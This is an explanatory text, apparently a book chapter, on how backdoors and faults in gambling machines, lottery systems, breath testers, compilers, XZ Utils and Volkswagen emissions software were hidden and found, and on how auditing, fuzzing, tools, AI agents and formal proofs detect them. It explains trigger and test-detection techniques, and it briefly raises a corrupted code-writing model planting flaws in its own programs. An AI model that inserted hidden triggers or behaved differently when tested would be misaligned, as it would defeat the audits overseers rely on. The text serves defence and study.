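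Engineers from the Gaming Control Board found no sign of tampering in the machines Kane had used. One engineer then studied the surveillance video and reproduced the fault within days. The manufacturer told casinos to turn off Double Up and began replacing the programs, which meant mailing new chips because the machines were not online. Nestor was still winning in Pennsylvania at the end of August, and had made more than $480,000 there by then. The FBI put Kane's winnings at over $500,000.

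Federal prosecutors charged both men with computer hacking and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013), an article by the law firm Proskauer, describes the dispute over the hacking charge. Prosecutors argued that the men had permission to play but not to obtain payouts the casino never intended. A magistrate judge disagreed in October 2012 and recommended dismissing the charge. He reasoned that gamblers sign no terms of use and that the software enforces the limits of play. He also found that the hacking law didn't cover a machine unconnected to any network. Prosecutors dropped the hacking charge in spring 2013 and the rest in November, so no court finally decided whether using the fault was a crime. Under the magistrate's reasoning, a casino can't rely on a rule that exists only in the manufacturer's specification to protect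 it from a glitch.

### Slot machines with predictable numbers

Most slot machines use a pseudorandom number generator, a program that starts from a number called the seed and calculates each later number from the one before. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it produces

```
1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, ...
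```

Like the die that always rolls one to six in order, this sequence would pass a test that only counts results. But anyone who knows the formula and sees a single number can calculate the rest.

Real generators have far more possible states, though sometimes not enough. One reader of Bruce Schneier's blog said he had repeatedly found card games whose generators used 32-bit seeds. Such a seed allows about 4.3 billion shuffles, whereas the first seven cards of a deck can come out in about 674 billion orders. Someone who knew the program and saw seven cards could therefore usually identify the shuffle and predict the rest of the deck.

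In June 2014, several Aristocrat Mark VI slot machines at the Lumiere Place casino in St. Louis paid out far more than expected. Surveillance video showed a man holding his phone near the screen, leaving, and coming back to win. He made just over $21,000 in two days. According to the Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* (2017), he belonged to a group that had obtained a machine of the same model and worked out how its random number generator behaved. Colleagues abroad used his recordings to predict when a machine would pay out. He did not alter the machines, so neither checking a hash of their software nor searching for extra files could have exposed him.

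Security staff arrested him and three others when they returned that December. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Four Russian Nationals Indicted On Fraud Charges* lists accusations involving at least ten casinos in Missouri, California and Illinois. Three of the men pleaded guilty and received two-year sentences, and the case against the fourth was dismissed. Investigators estimated that the group had made 15 to 20 trips worth up to about $100,000 each, which would total no more than $2 million.

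Fountain (2017) reported for NPR on June 2 that the Justice Department knew of no similar American cases since those arrests. Within a week, The Register's *Busted Russian casino hackers had an appetite for drugs and chocolate* (2017) described new charges involving casinos in Atlantic City and Philadelphia.

Aristocrat told WIRED, in a passage quoted by the news site OODA Loop, that it had been unable "to identify defects in the targeted games" and that its machines met strict regulatory standards. Both claims could be true if the standards were flawed and did not require random number generators to be unpredictable.

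Schneier (2017), in *Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators*, was unsure how much of WIRED's account was true but thought the weakness was easy to fix. A manufacturer could build the generator from any secure encryption method or hash function and keep mixing in real randomness from the machine. Machines already in casinos are harder to fix. They last for many years, and The Register points out that tight regulation of their code makes old generators difficult to upgrade.

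### A lottery's own security director

Eddie Tipton was director of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa nonprofit that helps run lotteries in about three dozen states. He supplied several of them with computers for drawing numbers, and The Gazette (2017) reports that he had installed code in the machines that let him predict the winning numbers.

The trigger was the date. According to the ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*, all six of the large prizes that investigators linked to Tipton came from drawings on November 23 or December 29, between 2005 and 2011. If every day were equally likely, the chance that six drawings would fall on only two dates would be less than 2 in a billion. But nobody could see this pattern among the other winners until investigators connected the six prizes to one man.

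The computers worked properly on ordinary days, so testing them then would have revealed nothing. To find the problem, someone independent of Tipton would have had to read all the code on the machines or run them with the clock set to other dates. Instead, the scheme came to light because a New York lawyer tried to claim a $16.5 million prize from a 2010 drawing but would not say who had bought the ticket. Investigators later recovered one of the number generators, reran past drawings on it and got the same winning numbers.

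A backdoor can stay hidden for so many years that prosecutors run out of time to bring charges. A jury convicted Tipton of two fraud counts in 2015, but the Iowa Supreme Court reversed part of that result in *State v. Tipton* (2017). He had argued that the state's three-year time limit had run out, and the court blamed unjustified delays in the investigation, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. Before the ruling, he had agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge. The Gazette reported that he was sentenced to up to 25 years and ordered to repay $2.2 million.

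Nevada's upcoming requirement for cryptographically secure generators addresses the method used in St. Louis. It won't protect older machines, and even a secure generator is predictable if somebody can guess its seed. An insider like Tipton could also leave a secure generator in place and add code that bypasses it on certain dates.

### Which checks failed, and what exposed the schemes

Harris had two separate methods, so there are six schemes to compare.

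| Scheme | Question the audit got wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| American Coin (alleged) | Is the audited version the one in use? | An informant |
| Harris's altered slot machines | Is the audited version the one in use? | The Board's laboratory staff |
| Harris's keno predictions | Is the rule right? | A suspicious prize claim |
| Game King | Is the rule right? | Repeated jackpots |
| St. Louis slot machines | Is the rule right? | Unusually high payouts |
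| Tipton's lottery computers | Does the program contain anything hidden? | A suspicious prize claim |

Predictable number generators count here as a failure of the rule, because a gambling machine's rule requires numbers that players cannot foresee. Four of the six schemes came to light through odd winnings or an odd attempt to collect them. Code review before approval exposed none of the six. This is weak evidence against code review, because faults that reviewers catch before approval don't become scandals, and the state's laboratory did fail some of the equipment it tested.

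Some victims are also more likely than others to discover a problem through winnings. In all four of those cases, a casino or lottery stood to lose a large sum and had records, cameras or claim procedures that could reveal the problem. American Coin's alleged victims were players who each lost a little and could not compare their results with anyone else's.

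## Reading source code for backdoors and errors

An independent reader of the code on Eddie Tipton's lottery computers could have found the condition that depended on the date. A source-code audit is a planned reading of this kind, in which the auditor tries to account for everything in the program that can affect a decision.

### An audit of the lending program

Suppose the lender's program contains both the wrong sign and the secret string, and the lender hires an auditor who knows about neither.

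The auditor first asks the lender for everything that can affect a decision. She needs the source code, the settings files, the outside code libraries, the scripts that build the executable, and the exact version of the compiler. Kroll and colleagues add the program's environment, because some programs behave differently depending on the time, the files on the computer or the hardware. She can check the lender's list by running the program and noting every file it opens. If it opens one that isn't on the list, the lender has to explain why.

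Next she builds the program herself and compares the hash of her executable with the hash of the installed one. If they differ, she has to find out why before going on, or she may spend weeks reading a program that nobody uses. The cause may be harmless, such as a date that the compiler writes into the file.

She then traces the paths that lead to a decision, working backwards from the outcome. Two conditions lead to an approval. One is the pair of tests on income and defaults, which implement the lender's written rule. The other is the comparison with the reference number, which is not in that rule. This step can be slow in a real program, where the comparison might be several files away from the line that grants the loan.

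As she reads, she lists every condition, constant and input that she cannot trace to the rule. The numbers 3 and 24 come from the rule, but the secret string does not. Staff use the reference number to find an application, so it should not affect the answer.

The wrong sign is harder to find because it doesn't look out of place. The auditor has to compare that line with the words "at least" in the rule, and a tired reader could easily overlook one missing character.

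She also runs static-analysis tools, which examine source code without running it. They can trace which inputs reach the approval, or warn about code that can never run. Type checking, a simple example that Kroll and colleagues give, prevents mistakes such as adding a number to a piece of text. A tracing tool would show that the reference number reaches the approval. It probably wouldn't flag the wrong sign, because "greater than" is an ordinary comparison and the tool isn't given the lending rule. These tools also warn about harmless code, and somebody has to check every warning.

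Finally, she records each finding in enough detail for the lender to reproduce it:

| Where | What the program does | Requirement it breaks | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income test | Refuses an applicant whose income is exactly three times the repayment | Income must be "at least" three times the repayment | Income 1,200, repayment 400, no defaults |
| Approval condition | Approves any application whose reference number ends in a fixed string | Nobody with a default in the past 24 months gets a loan | Resubmit a refused application with the string added |

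The record should also list any code she did not read. She might recommend adding an assertion, which Kroll and colleagues describe as a statement in the code that stops the program immediately when something is wrong. This assertion would stop the program whenever it was about to approve someone with a recent default, so it would also guard against a similar clause added later.

### What reviewers overlook

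The share of defects that human reviewers find is hard to measure, because usually nobody knows how many defects there were unless somebody planted them. In ordinary programs, the faults that reviewers missed come to light years later, as the Game King bug did, or never. Such cases show that reviewers can miss serious faults, but not what share they miss.

A well-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free code library that web servers use to encrypt their traffic. A computer connected to such a server can check that the connection is still open by sending a short message and a number giving the message's length. The server then sends the message back. The programmer had left out a check that the number matched the message's actual length. If the number was too large, the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords.

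According to *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (boyd, 2016), the flaw entered the code in 2011 and nobody identified it until 2014, although hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on the code and thousands of top computer scientists worked with it regularly. Many of them had probably used the library without ever reading the part that contained the flaw. A missing check is also harder to notice than a wrong one because there is no faulty code to see.

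Heartbleed was an accident, but some programmers hide faults deliberately for sport. The Underhanded C Contest invites them to write programs in the language C that look innocent but secretly misbehave. According to the contest's *FAQ*, a professor of information security at Binghamton University has run it since 2005. In the 2015 task, which concerned nuclear disarmament, each entry had to compare radiation readings from a warhead with a reference pattern and answer only yes or no, so that inspectors learned nothing else about the weapon. The program had to work properly in general but give a false "yes" in circumstances that the inspected country could arrange. Entries scored higher if they were short and readable, and if the fault, once found, would pass for an honest mistake.

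The contest drew more than 40 entries, and Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports that about a third of them used the same trick. Some calculations, such as dividing zero by zero, have no defined result, and the computer stores a special value called "not a number". Comparing this value with a threshold always gives the answer "false". Two lines that look equivalent can therefore behave differently:

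```
refuse  if score < 600,   otherwise approve
approve if score >= 600,  otherwise refuse
```

Both lines give the same answer for every ordinary score. When the score is undefined, the first line approves and the second refuses, so an auditor should check how each comparison handles undefined values. Few of these entries impressed the judges, partly because C programmers are wary of any division that lacks a check for zero. One runner-up left one letter out of a function's name, so a test for infinite values calculated a sine instead.

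The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote only about 60 lines. Two of his files used different definitions of a number type, so one passed on eight-byte numbers and the other read them as four-byte numbers. As a result, the comparison ignored half of the readings and made large differences between the rest look small. Each file looked correct by itself, and the rest of the program was a standard method for comparing readings. To find the fault, a reader had to check which definition each file had taken from elsewhere. A tool that compares definitions across files might well catch it, which is a good reason to use tools as well as human readers.

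The judges knew that every entry contained a flaw, and each programmer explained it in a separate file. An auditor has neither advantage, so she has less reason to keep looking if her first reading finds nothing. She may also have no agreed procedure to follow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, noted in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms-control verification.

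### The breath-test software in New Jersey

Police in New Jersey used a machine called the Alcotest 7110 to measure alcohol in drivers' breath, and its reading alone was enough to convict a driver. Twenty defendants challenged its reliability. The state's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge as special master, who heard four months of testimony and found the machine reliable. The court then sent the case, *State v. Chun*, back to him so that the defendants could have the machine's source code examined. In its order, the court let the defendants propose an independent software company to do this. It limited the analysis to whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported test results.

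The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) describes an error the reviewers found in the Alcotest. The machine measures each breath sample twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol, so two samples give four readings. If these disagree too much, the driver gives a third sample, which makes six readings. But the programmer had left room for only four in the list used to calculate the result, and the second fuel-cell reading was lost. The machine was supposed to report the lowest acceptable reading, so if the lost one was the lowest, the reported result was too high. For example, if the lost reading was 0.079 and the next lowest was 0.081, the error would put the driver over the legal limit of 0.08.

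This kind of mistake is called a buffer overflow. An expert for Draeger, the manufacturer, identified it, and the programmer responsible admitted it. The defendants' expert claimed to have found thousands of errors, but the state and Draeger replied that most of them were matters of style. The court largely agreed. It found that only one of the four main issues it considered in the code, the buffer overflow, could produce a wrong report.

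The two independent experts who evaluated the source code also missed an adjustment to the fuel-cell readings. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age and give readings that are too low, so the software sometimes raised them by up to a quarter of the difference between the infrared and fuel-cell readings. This became known only when Draeger's programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony.

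The defendants argued that software with one unknown adjustment might have others. The court rejected this argument because the machine had correctly measured solutions whose alcohol content was known, and because its fuel-cell reading was sometimes higher than its infrared reading, which would not happen if the software were always raising the lower reading. The second reason is better, because tests with known solutions had not exposed the buffer overflow and so could have missed another fault that appeared only in unusual cases.

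A separate mistake made the overflow harder to notice. An earlier court decision had accidentally described the permitted difference between readings as twice as large as intended, and the software used that doubled limit. As a result, the machine almost never required a third sample in Middlesex County, so the faulty code could rarely cause harm.

In March 2008 the court ruled that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use as evidence, subject to conditions. The state had to recalculate every three-sample result in the pending cases and could not treat two-sample results outside the proper range as sufficient proof of guilt. It also had to correct the software and restore a disabled feature that shut the machine down after a serious error. Future reports had to show the software version, and the public had to receive detailed notice of any changes. The court declined to require any particular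 programming standard.

Some faults in a decision system lie outside its code, so reading the code can't reveal them. In a later ruling, which followed a special master's report of May 2018, the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that the Alcotest was less reliable when the people calibrating it did not use a thermometer traceable to national measurement standards.

### When the executable does not match the source

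Auditors who also read the compiler's source code can still miss malicious code like that in Ken Thompson's 1984 compiler, which added a secret way in to the password check. A compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler translated, and Thompson pointed out that a corrupted compiler can detect when it is translating a new version of itself and add the malicious code again. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code. A reader will find nothing wrong, and recompiling the clean source with the corrupted compiler will reproduce the corruption.

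Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the problem in 1974, after examining an operating system for the US Air Force. In his dissertation, Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a way to detect it. It requires a second compiler that the auditor has reason to trust. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, and the test goes like this:

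```
first result  = suspect compiler's source, translated by the trusted compiler
second result = suspect compiler's source, translated by the first result
compare the second result with the suspect executable, bit by bit
```

The first result will usually differ from the suspect executable, because different compilers produce different machine instructions. But both come from the same source, so if the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, they behave the same way and their output should be identical when each compiles that source. If the suspect compiler has been adding something, the second result won't contain it and the files won't match. To escape detection, an attacker would also have to corrupt the trusted compiler in a way that produced the same addition.

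Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tested it on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a small, deliberately corrupted one. The compiler must always give the same output for the same source, or a mismatch proves nothing. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so the check would miss the lender's secret string, which is in the source.

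Reproducible builds extend the comparison to software in general. A build is reproducible if everybody who translates the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same executable. Developers must therefore remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and the order in which the tools read the files. Several people can then build the program separately and compare hashes, which exposes a tampered copy from any one of them or from the publisher. In Nevada, laboratories attest that the source produces software "materially identical" to the tested version. With a reproducible build, they could compare two hashes instead of making that judgement. Builders who all use the same corrupted compiler will still get matching hashes, however, so the compiler needs Wheeler's test as well.

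Neither method would have been much help against the backdoor in XZ Utils, a free data-compression package for Linux. Its developers published the code both in a public repository, which held the source and a history of changes, and in release archives, which were packaged copies for others to build from. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reported that the archives for versions 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and 5.6.1, released on March 9, contained malicious code, but someone looking at the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

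Andres Freund, a developer who found the backdoor, described how it worked in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, although no test in version 5.6.0 used them. The instruction that triggered its extraction was only in the release archives. It took effect only under certain conditions, such as when somebody was building a package for one of the main families of Linux, and Freund thought this was probably meant to hinder investigators. The target was SSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. SSH does not use the compression library directly, but several versions of Linux had modified SSH so that it loaded the library.

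Freund noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In his test, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected that someone had tampered with one Linux distribution's copy, then traced the problem to the original project and published his findings on March 29. By then, few distributions had adopted the new versions, most of them only in pre-release editions.

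A reproducible build from the release archive would have given everyone the same backdoored executable. The compiler had not been tampered with, so testing it would have revealed nothing. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra instruction, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a reviewer would have had to pick it out from many harmless differences. For an auditor of decision software, "the complete code" therefore has to mean the exact files that went into the build, including those that appear to be only test data.

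### Automated reviewers

Researchers can test an automated reviewer by planting backdoors and counting how many it finds. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, tested Lily this way. Lily is a tool that checks each change to a program before its developers accept it. It runs the new version on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records what kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input leads the new version to make a combination of requests that it did not make for earlier test inputs and that the old version does not make for the same input.

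One of their examples is vsFTPd, a file-transfer server. In 2011 attackers replaced its official release with one that gave full control of the computer to anyone whose username contained ":)". The two releases differed by 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed these to seven that a person needed to read.

In tests on 13 programs, each with a backdoor, Lily caught the backdoor in 90 percent of runs on single changes and raised false alarms in 0.2 percent of runs on clean code. For whole releases, those rates were 83 and 4.3 percent. If one change in 1,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about two false alarms for every backdoor it caught, which a project could probably tolerate. But it would probably miss the lender's secret string, because approving a loan instead of refusing it need not involve any unusual request to the operating system. The program can record either answer in the same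 way.

Language models can consider what code is for, so in principle they could notice that a reference number should not affect a loan. The available measurements are for a harder task, finding backdoors in executables without the source code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents used standard tools for examining machine code to look for backdoors planted in several network programs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 percent of the tasks. Across all models, 28 percent of tests on clean executables ended in a false report. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-positive rate below 0.001 percent.

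In one failure, Claude Opus 4.6 located the exact function that contained the backdoor and saw that it ran a command, but concluded this was probably a normal feature of the program. It never checked the source of the command, which was a message that any outsider could send. A human reviewer who assumes unfamiliar code must be there for a good reason can make the same mistake.

Later results on the same benchmark, in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, show that models with similar detection rates can differ greatly in false alarms:

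| Reviewer | What it examined | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | Single code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Executables | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest setting | Executables | 46% | 0% |

Lily had an easier task because it could compare two versions of each program. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a result of 0 percent does not show that the true rate is zero. The false-alarm rate matters a lot when backdoors are rare. If ten of 1,000 executables had a backdoor, a reviewer with Gemini's rates would flag about five of them and about 168 clean ones, so about 3 percent of its alarms would be correct.

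Stronger models have come out since these tests, and models generally handle source code better than machine code, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can now do with a lender's program. But a skilled person could have spotted the planted backdoors relatively easily, and an entry from the Underhanded C Contest would be a much harder test.

Models also write much new code, so reviewers have more to read, and often nobody can say from memory why a particular line is there. A regulator can't punish a model, so the company that submits the code has to answer for it as if an employee had written it. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may repeat its mistakes, for example by reading "at least" as "more than" both times.

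Thompson's argument also applies to some extent to models that write code, because a corrupted model could add flaws to its programs. People can read those programs, which makes them easier to check than a compiler's output. Wheeler's remedy is harder to apply, because two models given the same task will normally write different programs, so an auditor cannot compare them bit by bit. She can still have a second, independently developed model review the code.

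### Whether to disclose the source

Many people have proposed publishing the source code of decision software. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough to show that a decision process is fair, and that in many cases it isn't necessary. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict what it will do. A complete check would also require the input data, which may be private, and the environment in which the program ran. A log of what the program did doesn't solve the problem, because an outsider can't tell whether the log is accurate.

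In their view, disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptographic methods can keep a rule secret and still show that an organisation fixed it in advance and applied it. Disclosure can also do harm, since a tax office that published how it chooses returns to audit would help people avoid being chosen. Boyd adds that code does not settle what counts as fair. The Heartbleed flaw lasted for two and a half years even though the code was public and everybody agreed on the right outcome.

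The Alcotest case is probably the best argument for disclosing source code. The special master declared the machine reliable before the defendants could examine its code. The examination then revealed an error that could help convict an innocent driver and that had not come up in months of expert testimony. Kroll and colleagues could reply that a machine designed to be accountable would not have needed such an examination. But they also say that the tools available to engineers while they are designing a system are far more powerful than anything they can add afterwards. Reading the code may therefore be the best check on the many systems already in use. Freund's investigation of XZ Utils also depended on disclosure, which let him compare the public release archives with the public repository.

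But thieves can read public code too. Ron Harris's access to source code helped him cheat at keno, and a lender that published its program would also reveal any mistakes in it. New Jersey took a middle course and gave access to the defendants' experts, who had strong reason to look for faults. But Draeger's own expert found the buffer overflow, which suggests that a court can learn a lot by having both sides read the code.

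## What testing and mathematical proof can show about a program

An auditor who cannot read the lender's code, or doubts her own reading of it, can run the program on made-up applications and compare each answer with the written rule. If she submits 3,000 random applications and every answer is right, the program may still have faults, but she can estimate an upper limit on how often they cause wrong answers.

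### What a run of clean tests proves

If the program gives a wrong answer to a random application with probability p, the chance that n independent applications all get the right answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

After n tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that is 1 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the approximation as very accurate for large n, provided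 the trials are independent.

The limit applies only to applications drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, the version of the program with the wrong sign fails when income is exactly three times the repayment. If the auditor picks incomes at random, to the cent, between 0 and 5,000, only about one test in 500,000 will use that exact income, and 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss the fault. Real incomes are more often round numbers, so more of them may fall exactly on the boundary. If one real applicant in 500 does, 3,000 past applications would include about six such cases, and the auditor would almost certainly find the fault.

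Some software must fail so rarely that nobody can test it long enough to confirm its failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

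A lending program is easier to test because it may receive one application a minute in normal use and could answer thousands a second in a test. Butler and Finelli accept that such slow systems are an exception, but point out that someone must also check whether each answer is correct. The auditor could write her own version of the rule and compare the two programs automatically. But Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and the comparison would miss a mistake that both programs share.

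### Why random tests miss a trigger

A planted trigger can be far harder to hit by chance than any accidental bug. A 64-bit trigger, as long as eight characters of ordinary text, has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 18 billion billion. The table compares this trigger with the six-character string in the lender's program, assuming that each test uses a random reference number on an application that the rule would refuse.

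| Clean random tests | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of hitting the six-character string | Chance of hitting a 64-bit trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 6 million billion |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 18 trillion |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 37% | 5 in 100 billion |

At a billion tests a second, trying every 64-bit value would take about 585 years. The auditor therefore learns a lot about ordinary mistakes from a billion clean tests, but almost nothing about a trigger of this length. Her limit of 3 failures in a billion is still correct, because random applications set off the backdoor less often than that. But an insider who knows the trigger can put it in his application and make the program fail every time. Monitoring a slot machine's payback has a similar weakness, since a rare theft hardly changes the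 average.

### Using the code to choose tests

Instead of guessing, an auditor with access to the program can use a coverage tool, which records which parts of the program run during a test. After a million ordinary applications to the backdoored program, the tool would show that the reference number never matched the string. The auditor might need only a minute to read that line of code, but a large program will have many more untested lines, most of them harmless, such as code for handling a full disk.

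Complete coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct. If two test applicants have no defaults, a repayment of 400 and incomes of 500 and 2,000, one will fail the income test and the other will pass. Both results will be right even if the program uses the wrong comparison sign in that test. The coverage report shows that the line ran, but not that it gives the right answer at an income of 1,200.

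Fuzzing uses coverage to generate tests automatically. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and makes small random changes to them. It keeps any changed input that reaches new code, then repeats the process many times with the inputs it has kept. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that older fuzzers usually got stuck when a program compared part of the input with a long fixed value. Newer ones can split the comparison into single bytes, so that each correct byte counts as progress. For an eight-byte secret, this reduces the search from 2⁶⁴ possibilities to at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 systematic guesses. A fuzzer could therefore find a trigger in seconds that a billion random tests would almost certainly miss.

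The fuzzer also has to detect when an input has triggered a backdoor. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, which a well-written backdoor does not cause. Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA, which looks for unusual behaviour instead. One of their examples is a planted password, "let_me_in", in sudo, a tool for running commands as another user. Every other wrong password leads to an error message, but this one runs the command. ROSA first collects ordinary inputs for a minute. For each later input, it finds the collected one that took the most similar path through the code and checks whether both led to the same kinds of request to the operating system. ROSA needs only one version of a program, while Lily, a later tool by some of the same researchers, compares two.

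In tests on 17 backdoors, seven of them from real cases, ROSA found each backdoor in at least some runs and succeeded in 87 percent of all runs. It took an hour and a half on average, and a person then had to check about seven suspicious inputs. An older tool, Stringer, found four of the 17 and raised 44 times as many false alarms.

The researchers left out the XZ Utils backdoor because its trigger required a digital signature that only the attacker could produce. A fuzzer can't detect when a signature is partly correct, so it has to guess the whole signature at once. Fuzzing therefore works best on triggers that a program compares directly with a stored value.

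ROSA would probably miss the lender's backdoor because, like Lily, it monitors only requests to the operating system. But if the auditor has added the assertion against loans to recent defaulters, the planted clause will crash the program as soon as the fuzzer completes the string on a recent defaulter's application.

### The Volkswagen emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and changed how the car operated during them. Regulators measured exhaust on a dynamometer, a machine that holds a car in place while its wheels turn. The driver had to follow a published speed profile, which in the main US test lasted 1,877 seconds and covered 11 miles. Publishing the profile let anyone repeat the test fairly, but it also gave manufacturers an exact description of what to detect.

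The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), the council wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. The engineers put portable equipment in the cars and drove them on highways, in cities and through hills in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third met the standard except in hilly country. On California's dynamometer, however, the first two cars emitted about half the limit or less.

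The engineers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none, and they had started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. These precautions ruled out some innocent explanations for the difference but did not show its cause. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two worst cars were Volkswagens. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. In September 2015, its engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a "defeat device", the legal term for a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving. Scientific American reported that the company admitted 11 million vehicles had the software.

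In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later found the logic in the cars' firmware, the software stored in the engine's control computer. They worked from copies of the firmware and from technical documents that car enthusiasts traded online. Those documents might have been altered, so the researchers checked important parts against the firmware.

The software began each suitable trip in its clean mode and compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. Later versions held up to seven pairs of curves, and each pair gave the smallest and largest distance a car could have covered by each moment of a particular test. Once the car's distance had fallen outside the limits of every pair, the software switched to its road settings. Those settings could change the fuel injection and send less exhaust gas back through the engine, which lowers soot but raises nitrogen oxides. Less soot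 meant less wear on the filter, which New York's attorney general alleged would otherwise last 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000.

The documents called this switch the "acoustic condition", so a reviewer who trusted the name would have expected it to control engine noise. The supplier, Bosch, wrote the code, and the carmaker set its numbers, including the curves. A reviewer who had the code without those numbers would have seen a general comparison of time and distance, but not that the curves matched official tests.

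Contag and colleagues then wrote a tool that searched firmware for the same pattern of two curves that shared a time value and set a lower and an upper limit on distance. It flagged 406 of 926 copies. In 247 of these, the tool also confirmed that the switch changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas. The tool was not designed to find other methods, so the researchers had to study a Fiat 500X by hand to discover that it cleaned its exhaust system less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test.

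A backdoor like Eddie Tipton's misbehaves only on rare occasions, but the Volkswagen software misbehaved on nearly every ordinary drive. It escaped official tests because they all used the same few driving patterns, so even thousands of clean results would not have shown how the cars behaved on the road. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a news release from UC San Diego that dynamometer testing "is just not enough anymore". For the same reason, the lender's auditor should make her test applications look like real ones. If she sends all 3,000 overnight from one account, somebody could have written the program to recognize them, give them the right answers, and treat other applications differently.

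### Proving something about every input

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input. It needs a mathematical specification of the requirement, a model of what each instruction does, and a proof that the program, as modeled, meets the specification.

For the lender, one requirement is that nobody with a default in the past 24 months gets a loan. To check the backdoored program, the auditor looks at each way in which it can approve an application:

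```
case 1   Both the income test and the default test succeed.
         The applicant has no recent default, so the requirement holds.
case 2   The reference number ends in the secret string.
         Nothing follows about defaults, so the requirement fails.
```

The proof fails at the planted clause, and a tool called a solver can work out from the comparison which reference number causes the failure. The length of the string makes no difference, because the auditor reasons about the condition instead of guessing values for it. The clean program has no second case, so the proof succeeds and covers every income, repayment and reference number.

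That proof would also succeed for the program with the wrong sign, which refuses too many people but never approves anyone with a recent default. To catch the wrong sign, the auditor has to try to prove that the program approves an application if and only if the income is at least three times the repayment and there is no recent default. This proof fails because the program refuses applicants whose income is exactly three times the repayment, such as an income of 1,200 and a repayment of 400.

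A proof can also rely on a wrong model of the program. Suppose the program stores money in cents as a 32-bit number, which can be at most 2,147,483,647. If the monthly repayment is 715,827,883 cents, or about 7.2 million dollars, three times that amount is too large to store, and on most computers the result becomes negative. Any income is greater than a negative number, so the applicant passes the income test. A proof that treats numbers as unlimited would miss this mistake, even if every step were valid.

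### The seL4 kernel

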